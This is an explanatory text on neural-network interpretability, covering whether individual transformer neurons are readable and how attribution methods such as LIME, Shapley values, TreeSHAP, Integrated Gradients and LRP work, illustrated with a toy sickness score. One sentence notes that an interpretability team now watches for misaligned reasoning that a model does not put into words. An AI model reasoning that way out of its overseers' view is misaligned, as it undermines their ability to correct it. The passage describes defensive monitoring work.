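The neuron is the obvious place to start. In a transformer, "neuron" usually means a unit in one of the layers between the attention steps. Its activation is a number computed from the model's current internal state. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the neuron multiplies one fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that later layers take as input.

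For several years, most researchers thought that reading neurons one at a time was hopeless. Anthropic (2023) found the neuron "not to be a natural unit for human understanding." When its researchers rated the neurons of a small language model from 0 to 14, the median neuron got 0 because the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The best-known example of a hard-to-read neuron, from an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

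The standard explanation was **superposition**, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction instead of its own neuron. Two neurons can hold three concepts, as three arrows at 120 degrees to one another. To read off a concept, one measures how far the current state points along its arrow. The reading is 1 if only that concept is present and −0.5 if only one of the others is, and treating negative readings as zero removes that error. The scheme fails when two concepts occur together, because each then reads 0.5 instead of 1, so it suits concepts that rarely do. It also leaves each neuron involved in several unrelated concepts. On this view, someone who wants to read the network must first train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to recover the directions.

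Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misread their own evidence. He had helped find the original examples in InceptionV1, an image network in which hardly any neuron in the last layer made sense. He retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the cat-and-car neuron turned out to detect a V shape that cats and cars share.

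Each neuron in a language model has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its activation. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. Many that appear to mix several jobs seem to him to have grown from a single starting point. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", even though that phrase does not contain "iy".

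In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. The increase to 90% is partly due to newer models and better tools, and partly to a different way of counting. He concedes that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one thing. The figure comes from preliminary audits, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the same company, soon added measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert layers of another Qwen model, its loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a second model could tell text that made the neuron fire from random text 95% of the time, though random text is an easy contrast. The second model could also write passages that made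 the neuron fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The researchers accept that some neurons mix unrelated things.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the Gospels. In both cases it adds the word "John", once for the tool John the Ripper and once for the evangelist. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure can't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because it is a share of cases rather than of neurons, but it weakens the old argument that a neuron with unrelated triggers must have an uninterpretable effect.

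A readable description can still be misleading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several standard methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon appeared to react to photographs of people. Plausible labels alone would therefore be weak evidence about neurons. Predictions and interventions are better evidence, and both November studies used them.

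The older view may also be partly right. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP neurons, where it would cause too much interference. If that is right, the neurons are readable, but the residual stream that carries information between them is still compressed.

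### From readable neurons to a readable prediction

Even if every neuron had a short, correct label, a deep network would be about as hard to inspect as a tree ensemble, in which each part makes sense but far too many parts contribute to a single prediction.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token of text to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the count rose from about 14,000 neurons to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons in total. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, reading 286,000 labels at one a second would take more than three days for a single token. The count rose much less in some other families, only 1.4-fold in Granite, though those families also cover a narrower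 range of sizes.

A list of labels also leaves out how the neurons affect one another. To explain why the Llama model answered "John" to the question about passwords, we would need to know which earlier neurons made this one fire, what information attention brought in from other words, and what else pushed towards the same answer. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a person can recognize the concepts but still has to work out how they combined.

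When Cammarata's essay appeared, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, as *Media Monitor* reports, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings was understood. The measurements published in November partly address Potts's criticism but do little to address Hilton's, which concerns the whole computation.

Partial knowledge of a network can still be useful. In their second article, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their labels and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be to decompose models fully into parts that people can interpret, but that over the past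 year the team has turned to safety work with quicker results, such as watching for misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words. Lindsey attributes the change to the urgency of that work, not to a discovery that full decomposition is impossible.

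## Explaining a prediction with a local surrogate or Shapley values

Someone who can't follow a model's calculations can still change its inputs and see how the output changes. Leave-one-out, LIME and Shapley values all use this approach to give each feature a number, but they differ in which altered inputs they use and how they combine the outputs. For the patient with a sickness score of 2, these differences are enough to change the sign of a feature's number.

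Each method needs a rule for what the model receives in place of an absent feature. Here an absent symptom counts as 0, so we compare the patient with someone who has no symptoms, called the reference. Other rules, such as averaging over other patients, can change the results. The value function v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. For this patient, v is 0 with neither symptom, 5 with either one alone and 2 with both.

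### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes one feature at a time and records the change in the prediction. Without the fever, the patient would score 5 instead of 2, so fever gets 2 − 5 = −3, and cough gets −3 in the same way. A model with M features needs only M + 1 runs, and each number can be checked by repeating two runs.

Each −3 is correct for its own comparison, but adding them doesn't give the symptoms' combined effect. They sum to −6, while the patient scores 2 points more than someone with no symptoms. The method can also miss redundant features. Suppose another model gives 5 points to anyone with at least one symptom. Removing either symptom from a patient with both leaves the score unchanged, so each symptom gets 0, even though the whole score of 5 comes from the symptoms.

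### LIME

LIME looks at more than one removal at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single input, which makes it a local surrogate. The method describes the input x as a list x′ of ones and zeros for the presence of parts that people recognize, such as words in a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It switches off random parts, runs the complex model f on each altered input z, and gives more weight to the results for inputs closer to x. The explanation is the simple model g that solves

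ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here G is the class of simple models allowed, L measures how badly g imitates f, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models and a weighted squared error:

L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weights fall as inputs get further from x. For Ω, they capped the number of features at K. They picked the K features with lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then refitted their weights by least squares.

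The sickness score has only four possible inputs, so we can use each of them once instead of sampling. If D² is the number of symptoms removed and σ is about 1.2, the weights are 1 for both symptoms, 0.5 for each alone and 0.25 for neither. The surrogate has the form a + bF + bC, with the same b for both symptoms because the model treats them alike. Its weighted error is

(2 − a − 2b)² + 2 × 0.5 × (5 − a − b)² + 0.25a²

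Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2.25a + 3b = 7 and 3a + 5b = 9, so a is about 3.56 and b, the weight on each symptom, is −1/3. The surrogate predicts 2.89 for a patient whose real score is 2.

The −1/3 depends heavily on the kernel width:

| Kernel width σ | Weight with one symptom removed | Weight with both removed | Attribution of each symptom | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
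| 0.66 | 0.1 | 0.01 | −2.27 | 2.07 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.33 | 2.89 |
| 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | +0.56 | 3.58 |
| very large | 1 | 1 | +1 | 4 |

The attribution approaches −3, the leave-one-out answer, as the kernel narrows and rises to +1 as it widens, changing sign when σ is about 1.4. Both ends of the table describe the model correctly. Close to this patient, losing a symptom raises the score, but across all four kinds of patient, those with a given symptom score 1 point more on average than those without it. No kernel width is naturally the right one for a "local" explanation here, so the user has to choose it.

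The user also has to choose the parts, the distance, the number of samples, the cap K and what replaces a missing part (Ribeiro and colleagues used grey for image patches). The sampling procedure also affects the fit, because an input drawn twice as often counts twice as much. *Why Should I Trust You?* describes LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because of the weights, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the random sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Taking more samples would reduce that uncertainty but would not help the user choose σ.

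Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear surrogate may fail if the model is highly non-linear even near the input. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the sampled inputs and reporting the result to the user. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, that check would show that the surrogate here accounts for less than 2% of the weighted variation in the four scores, so nobody should rely on its −1/3.

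Even a rough surrogate with imprecise attributions can expose a serious flaw in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset.

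### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised a rule in the early 1950s for dividing what a group earns among its members. Applied to a prediction, the rule starts from the reference, adds the features one at a time, and measures how much each one changes the output. The change usually depends on which features have already been added, so the rule averages each feature's effect over every possible order.

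| Order | Change when fever arrives | Change when cough arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | +5 | −3 |
| Cough, then fever | −3 | +5 |
| Average | +1 | +1 |

Fever and cough therefore each have a Shapley value of (5 − 3)/2 = +1. The changes within each order add up to 2, the difference between the predictions for the patient and the reference, so the Shapley values also add up to 2.

With M features there are M! orders, but many of them lead to the same comparison. The usual formula groups them by the set S of features that come before feature i:

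φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, since the features in S can come in |S|! orders and the ones after i in (M − |S| − 1)! orders. The second bracket is the change when i joins S. With four features, the weight is 1/4 for the empty set, 1/12 for each of the three single features and each of the three pairs, and 1/4 for the set of all three others. Each size of set gets 1/4 in total, because feature i is equally likely to come first, second, third or last in a random order.

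Leave-one-out measures a feature's contribution only when that feature is added last. Shapley values average the contribution over all orders, so they avoid leave-one-out's failure on the model that gives 5 points if either symptom is present. The first symptom added contributes 5 points and the second contributes 0, so each gets an average of 2.5.

You can also get fever's Shapley value more quickly from the formula 5F + 5C − 8FC. Each feature gets its own term in full and an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, so fever gets 5 − 8/2 = 1. This even split of the −8 hides the interaction.

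The +1 is harder to interpret than the −3 because it is an average. Fever changes this patient's score by +5 without the cough and by −3 with it. A doctor who took the +1 to mean that treating the fever would lower the score by 1 would be wrong, because it would raise the score by 3. The main argument for using the average anyway is that it is the only attribution that satisfies a certain set of axioms.

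### The cost of exact values

An exact calculation requires evaluating v for all 2ᴹ subsets of the M features. At a thousandth of a second per evaluation, 20 features would take about 17 minutes and 30 features about 12 days. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider exact values generally infeasible beyond about 20 features.

The simplest workaround is to average over a random sample of orders. For the sickness score, each random order gives fever either +5 or −3, so the results have a standard deviation of 4. After 100 orders, the standard error is 0.4, which is large next to a true value of 1. Halving the standard error would take four times as many orders.

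### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee found a more efficient way to estimate Shapley values by connecting them to LIME. Both methods produce an additive explanation, g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₘz′ₘ, where each z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Lundberg and Lee worked out which settings make LIME's regression return the Shapley values exactly. There must be no complexity penalty, the error must be squared error, and the weights must be

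π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where s is the number of features present and C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. They noted that econometricians had proposed an equivalent formulation in 1988.

The weight is infinite when s is 0 or M, because the denominator is then zero. Any error on an infinitely weighted point would make the total error infinite, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly at those points. Matching at the empty set makes φ₀ equal the reference output, and matching at the full set then makes the attributions add up to the prediction minus the reference output, a property called completeness. LIME's finite weights impose neither condition, which is why its surrogate could predict 2.89 for a score of 2. In practice, software imposes the two conditions as equations and fits the remaining points by weighted regression.

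For the sickness score, the conditions are φ₀ = 0 and φ_fever + φ_cough = 2. The two patients with one symptom have equal weights, so the regression minimizes (5 − φ_fever)² + (5 − φ_cough)² and gives each symptom a value of 1. The surrogate matches the score exactly for the patient and the reference, but it predicts 1 for someone with only a fever, whose real score is 5.

This kernel also isn't local like LIME's, whose weights always fall with distance from the original input. With 10 features, an input with one feature removed has a weight of 0.1, and so does an input with nine removed, while one with five removed has about a seventieth of that. Wide LIME kernels happened to give +1 for the sickness score because equal weights also return the Shapley values when there are two features, but with more features they generally don't.

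In 2017 Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with averaging over random feature orders, using one input to each of two decision trees. One tree used all 10 of its features and the other used only 3 of 100. They varied the number of model runs and repeated each estimate 200 times at each number. Kernel SHAP estimated Shapley values more accurately with the same number of runs, particularly with a lasso penalty added to its regression. This is partly because every run in a joint regression helps to estimate the Shapley values of all the features.

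LIME's estimates could differ significantly from the Shapley values, and in an earlier version of the experiment its kernel reversed the direction of some effects. Lundberg and Lee rightly took this as evidence that the choice of kernel matters. But the reversal doesn't show that LIME's answer was wrong, since a reversal also occurs with the sickness score when the two kernels summarize different sets of comparisons. The test is now mainly of historical interest because faster algorithms compute exact Shapley values for trees like these.

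Musco and Witter (2024) improved Kernel SHAP in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. They kept the regression but changed how subsets are sampled. Kernel SHAP favours very small and very large subsets, a choice they call heuristic. With 10 features, it is almost three times as likely to draw a subset of size 1 as one of size 5. Their version makes every size equally likely and corrects for this in the regression. They proved that, for M features, a number of model runs roughly proportional to M log M is enough, with high probability, to fit the full regression almost as well as the exact Shapley values do. In their experiments, the average error was about half that of the optimized Kernel SHAP in the SHAP library.

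### TreeSHAP

For trees, an algorithm can compute exact Shapley values without evaluating every subset. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) begins with a slow method, which finds v(S) by sending a case down the tree. Where a split tests a feature in S, the case follows the branch that matches its value. Where a split tests an absent feature, the case follows both branches, each weighted by the share of training cases that went that way. The resulting weighted average of the leaf values is v(S). This treats absent features differently from the 0 used above. Repeating the process for every subset takes time proportional to T × L × 2ᴹ, for T trees with up to L leaves each.

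TreeSHAP, the fast version, handles all the feature subsets in one pass. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether a case reaches it, and a path in a tree of depth D has at most D of them. Each of these features multiplies the leaf's weight by a factor. If the feature is in the subset, the factor is 1 when the case passes the path's tests on that feature and 0 when it fails. If the feature is not in the subset, the factor is the share of training cases that pass.

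The weights in the Shapley formula depend only on how many features are present, so the algorithm keeps one running total for each possible number of present features as it moves down the tree. For a path with 10 features, that means 11 totals instead of 1,024 products. At the leaf, it applies the Shapley weights and credits each feature on the path. The running time is proportional to T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L is the maximum number of leaves per tree, and D is the maximum depth.

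The four-leaf tree for the sickness score shows how the leaves' contributions add up to fever's Shapley value, again setting absent features to 0. Fever comes first in half of the orders and second in the other half, so each leaf's value is weighted by one half. The leaf for both symptoms holds a 2, and adding fever second moves the patient into it, which contributes +1. The leaf for fever alone holds a 5, and adding fever first moves the patient into it, which contributes +2.5. The leaf for cough alone also holds a 5, but adding fever second moves the patient out of it, which contributes −2.5. The leaf for neither symptom holds 0 and contributes nothing. The total is +1, as before.

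Lundberg and colleagues reported that TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain a prediction from a model with 100 features and 1,000 trees of depth 10. The slow method would have had to go through all 2¹⁰⁰ subsets of the features.

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) made this faster still, using another way of writing the Shapley value. A feature's Shapley value is its expected effect when every other feature is present with probability p, averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1. In the sickness score, fever adds an expected 5 − 8p when the cough is present with probability p, which averages to 5 − 4 = 1. At p = 1 this gives −3, the leave-one-out answer.

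For a tree, the expected effect is a polynomial in p, and Wettenstein and colleagues found that evaluating it at eight values of p gives the average to the limit of ordinary computer precision, even for very deep trees. On 12 benchmark models, their method, Quadrature-TreeSHAP, was 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on ordinary processors, and XGBoost has adopted it. It also speeds up the computation of interaction values, which assign a number to each pair of features, by a factor of 4 to 58. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) presents a related algorithm and reports that it was faster than Quadrature-TreeSHAP in 17 of 18 tests on a graphics processor.

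Explaining many predictions against a dataset of reference cases can take much longer, because a simple method pairs every prediction with every reference case. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) describes an earlier algorithm that processes the trees and the reference cases in advance, so that the work grows with the number of predictions plus the number of reference cases, instead of their product. For 10,000 predictions and 1,000 reference cases, that is 11,000 units of work instead of 10 million.

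### Sums and votes

The hardness results of Bassan and colleagues concern ensembles that vote for a class, whereas TreeSHAP explains the sum of the trees' outputs. *Fast TreeSHAP* (2021) points out that a feature's Shapley value for this sum is the sum of its Shapley values for the individual trees, so TreeSHAP can handle each tree separately and add the results. For example, we could write the sickness score as the sum of three small trees that output 5F, 5C and −8FC. Fever's Shapley value is 5 for the first tree, 0 for the second and −4 for the third, for a total of 1.

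Now suppose we want to explain the clinic's decision to refer patients who score 4 or more. The decision is 0 for someone with no symptoms, 1 for someone with either symptom alone and 0 for the patient with both. Fever changes the decision by +1 when we add it first and −1 when we add it second, so its Shapley value, the average of these changes, is 0. We can't calculate this value one tree at a time, because whether fever changes the decision depends on how close the other trees' total is to the threshold.

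Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that an algorithm can compute Shapley values in polynomial time for a tree ensemble that outputs a number, whether absent features are filled in from a single reference or from randomly drawn cases. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard when the trees vote, even with a single reference.

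The proof for votes again converts a logical formula into trees, but this ensemble votes yes only if every clause holds and an extra feature E is present. If the reference sets every feature to 0 and the input sets every feature to 1, each subset of the other features corresponds to one assignment of true and false. Adding E changes the vote exactly when that assignment satisfies every clause. E's Shapley value is therefore above zero if and only if such an assignment exists. No known algorithm can always determine quickly whether one does.

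People can often avoid the problem by explaining the score behind the decision. A forest that averages its trees' probabilities is a sum, and so is a boosted classifier before the final step that turns its total into a probability. But the explanation of the score can differ from the explanation of the decision. For the clinic, fever gets +1 for the score and 0 for the referral. If a patient wanted to know why the clinic didn't refer them, TreeSHAP would explain their score instead.

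Marzouk and colleagues also show that the speed depends heavily on how absent features are filled in. If their values must follow the distribution among cases that match the present features, computing exact Shapley values can be NP-hard even for a single tree.

### Large networks

Deep networks have no tree structure to exploit, and Marzouk and colleagues proved that computing Shapley values is computationally hard for several kinds of network, even with a single reference. Researchers estimate the values for these models instead, which takes a lot of computation when inputs are large. In a model that answers questions about images, one picture can take up more than a thousand tokens, the units the model processes. Kernel SHAP may need to run such a model thousands of times to explain one answer.

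One solution is to train a second network, called an explainer, to predict the attributions. FastSHAP trains the explainer to minimize Kernel SHAP's regression error, averaged over many inputs. The explainer can then return all the attributions for a new input in a single pass. However, each training step requires new runs of the original model, and the method assumes inputs of a fixed length.

Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, adapted the idea to models that take images and text. Their method, Seq2SHAP, runs the original model on random subsets of each training example, stores the outputs and computes rough Kernel SHAP estimates from them. It then trains the explainer to reproduce those estimates from the original model's internal state halfway through its layers. Explaining a new answer takes two runs of the original model and one of the small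 explainer. In their tests, Seq2SHAP was 187 times faster than Kernel SHAP, with little loss in accuracy.

They used it to test whether a model had used the picture. A model may answer "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana that is visibly not yellow. Their value function measures how close the answer is to the one the model would give from the text alone, so a piece of the input with a positive attribution moves the model towards that text-only answer. They combined the attributions into one score per answer and divided the answers of nine models into ten equal groups by score. Accuracy fell from 96% in the group with the lowest scores to 15% in the group with the highest.

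This is good evidence that the combined score is informative. It is weaker evidence about individual tokens, since the score averages over all the words and all the image parts. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also grouped neighbouring image patches to reduce the number of features, so image attributions can be no finer than these groups. The explainer learns from noisy Kernel SHAP estimates, so close agreement with Kernel SHAP does not establish how far either is from the exact values, which nobody can compute at this size.

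## Explaining a prediction with gradients and backpropagation

Backpropagation can help explain a network's prediction with less computation than Kernel SHAP, which may need to run the model thousands of times. Besides its use in training the weights, it can compute how the output responds to every input in a single backward pass. Several explanation methods use this pass or a modified version of it. These methods need a model with usable gradients, so they don't work on tree ensembles, whose output is flat except where it jumps.

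### Gradients and saturation

The gradient with respect to a feature is the slope of the output as that feature alone changes. To give the sickness score a slope, we let each symptom take any value between 0 and 1. The smooth version of the score is f(a, b) = 5a + 5b − 8ab, where a is fever and b is cough. The slope for fever is 5 − 8b, which is −3 for the patient with both symptoms, and the slope for cough is also −3.

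**Gradient times input** multiplies each slope by the feature's value. In a linear model, this gives exactly what each feature adds to the prediction. For the sickness score, both values are 1, so each symptom gets −3 and the total is −6, as with leave-one-out. The two methods agree here because the smooth score is a straight line in each symptom separately, so the slope stays the same as that symptom goes from 1 to 0. In most networks the line bends, so the two methods give different answers.

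When a function bends and goes flat, its gradient can miss an important feature completely, a problem called saturation. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the one-feature example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the gradient gives x no credit, even though x alone raised the output to 1.

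**SmoothGrad** adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. This makes heatmaps of images less speckled, but it helps with saturation only if the noise moves some copies onto the sloping part of the function. In the example above, noise with a standard deviation of 1 moves about 16% of the copies below x = 1, so SmoothGrad gives a slope of 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it gives almost 0. The user has to choose the amount of noise, as with LIME's kernel width. For the sickness score, SmoothGrad still gives −3, because the noise averages out. Some versions average the absolute slopes instead, which loses the sign.

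### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed adding up the slopes along the whole way from a reference input x′ to the actual input x. Take the straight line x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. Over a very short step dα, feature i changes by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)dα, and it changes the output by that amount times its slope at that point. Adding up feature i's share of every step gives its Integrated Gradients attribution:

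IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Since the steps together make up the whole change in the output, the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), which is completeness.

For the sickness score, a = b = α along the line from no symptoms to both. Fever's slope is 5 − 8α, which falls from 5 to −3 and crosses 0 at α = 0.625. Its average is 5 − 4 = 1, so fever gets +1, and so does cough. In the saturated example, the slope is 1 for half the way and 0 for the rest, and x changes by 2, so x gets 2 × ½ = 1, the full rise in the output.

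The −3 and the +1 measure different things. Along the line, the score is 10α − 8α², which rises to about 3.1 and then falls to 2. The gradient describes only the end of the line, where the score is falling. It correctly predicts that easing the fever from 1 to 0.9 would raise the score to 2.3. Integrated Gradients covers the whole line, including the rise, so it can divide the 2 points between the symptoms.

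Software approximates the integral with a sum over a number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to the correct total. Their formula takes the slope at the end of each step, so with 20 steps it gives each symptom 0.8. The total is then 1.6 instead of 2, so the user would know to take more steps.

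The +1 is also the Shapley value, but Integrated Gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers, the input is (1, 3) and the reference is (0, 0). Along the straight line from the reference to the input, the first number is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to it. The Shapley values are ½ each, because the output stays at 0 until both numbers have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

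Yes-or-no features raise a further difficulty, because Integrated Gradients relies on the model's behavior in cases that don't exist, such as a half-present symptom. The formula 5a + 5b − 8ab² gives the same four sickness scores as before and differs only in its scores for partly present symptoms, yet Integrated Gradients now gives fever +2⅓ and cough −⅓. The Shapley values stay at +1 each, since they use only the four real cases. This problem matters less for pixels, which can be half as bright, than for words, because there is usually no word halfway between a blank input and a real word.

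Even so, the method can expose faults in a model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts the activity of molecules, and it gave identical attributions to atoms with quite different neighbours. They investigated and found that the architecture did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

### Passing a total back through the layers

**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) starts with the output itself and hands it back from layer to layer. Each neuron divides its share, called its relevance, among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it:

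Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the value of input i times its weight into neuron j. A common version of the rule adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

To apply this rule to the sickness score, we can use the network 5a + 5b − 8 × ReLU(a + b − 1), which reproduces all four scores. Its ReLU unit outputs 1 only if the patient has both symptoms. For such a patient, each symptom gets 5 through its direct connection to the output, and the ReLU unit gets −8 to divide among its inputs. The unit received 1 from fever, 1 from cough and −1 from its bias, a constant that belongs to the unit. If the bias counts as an input, fever and cough get −8 each and the bias gets +8. Each symptom then ends up with 5 − 8 = −3, and the total is 2 only when we include the bias. If the rule ignores the bias, the symptoms get −4 each from the unit and end up with +1 each. Whether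 fever appears to raise or lower the score therefore depends on how the rule treats the bias. In ReLU networks, the version that counts the bias as an input always matches gradient times input, apart from the small stabilizing constant.

**DeepLIFT** works with changes from a reference instead, here the patient with no symptoms. For that patient, the ReLU unit's input is −1 and its output is 0. With both symptoms, both are 1. The input rose by 2 and the output by 1, so DeepLIFT's basic rule, Rescale, multiplies each contribution through the unit by ½. Each symptom gets 5 − 8 × ½ = +1, and nothing is left over for the bias, which is the same in both cases. DeepLIFT also works under saturation, because it compares two points rather than taking the slope at one. It needs one run on the reference, one on the input and one backward pass.

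**Deep SHAP**, from Lundberg and Lee, combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values. It computes Shapley values for each small component of the network, where they are easy to find, and passes them back using DeepLIFT's multipliers. This changes nothing for a unit with one input, so the result for the sickness network is again +1 and +1. It can change the result for a component that takes a maximum. In one of their examples, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earn the highest of these numbers in dollars. Gradient times input assigns all $5 to the first man, whereas the Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0.

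### When the same function gets different scores

Sundararajan and colleagues object that methods like LRP and DeepLIFT can depend on how a network arranges its calculations. They compare these two networks:

- Network A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- Network B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks agree on every input. They could differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both return 0. For x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both return 1. With (0, 0) as the reference where a method needs one, the attributions of x₁ and x₂ are:

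| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, ignoring biases | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| LRP, with biases as inputs | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

In network A, the −1 enters the outer unit, whose input rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT therefore halves both contributions, the 3 from x₁ and the −1 from x₂. In network B, the −1 belongs to x₁'s own unit, so it reduces only x₁'s contribution. Gradients don't have this problem because the chain rule gives the same slope however the network divides the computation among its units.

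Deep SHAP uses the Rescale multipliers here, so it also gives 2 and −1 for network B, which are not the exact Shapley values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods whose results don't depend on a network's internal arrangement, which is true of exact Shapley values but not of Deep SHAP's approximation. Sarpong and Commey class DeepLIFT's Rescale rule as independent of the arrangement, but the table shows that it is not.

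How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. A loan applicant has no reason to care where the constants are in a network, and two training runs could produce different arrangements of the same function. An engineer who wants to know how a particular network reaches its output might reasonably want the explanation to reflect its arrangement.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM explains image classifiers built from convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors across a picture. Each detector in the last convolutional layer produces a coarse map of where its pattern appears. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each map, uses that average as the map's weight, adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. It then enlarges the result to the size of the picture.

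The heatmap shows a region rather than individual pixels, and its values don't add up to the prediction. The averaging can also erase evidence. If a detector responds equally in two places, and the gradient is +1 in one and −1 in the other, the average is 0 and the detector disappears from the map. A variant called HiResCAM avoids this by multiplying the gradient and the response at each location. Grad-CAM can't explain the sickness score, which has no spatial layout.

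### What attention layers break

In a transformer, an attention layer builds a new vector for each word from a weighted average of vectors called values, one for each word it draws on. To get the weights, the layer compares two other sets of vectors, called queries and keys, and a function called softmax converts the results into weights that add up to 1. The layer therefore multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input.

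The sickness score shows why a product causes trouble. Gradient times input charges the whole −8 to fever and again to cough, which is how the total came to −6. A rule that preserves the total has to divide the product somehow:

| Treatment of the −8 | Fever | Cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge it in full to both | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Hold fever constant and charge it to cough | +5 | −3 | 2 |
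| Split it equally | +1 | +1 | 2 |

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) showed that attention generally fails to preserve the total in a similar way, and that layer normalization is worse. Layer normalization rescales a vector so that its numbers always have about the same spread, so making every input 10% larger leaves the output almost unchanged. Gradient times input, summed over all the inputs, measures the effect of exactly that kind of scaling. Going backward through the layer multiplies the total by ε/(ε + Var), where Var is the variance of the inputs and ε is a tiny constant. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, only about 0.001% of the total remains.

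Their repair holds the attention weights and the normalizing factor constant at the values they had when the network made its prediction. Both layers then become linear, so LRP can pass relevance through them as usual. In code, this takes only a few changes before running gradient times input. However, queries and keys get no relevance, so the explanation covers what the attended words contributed but not why the network attended to them.

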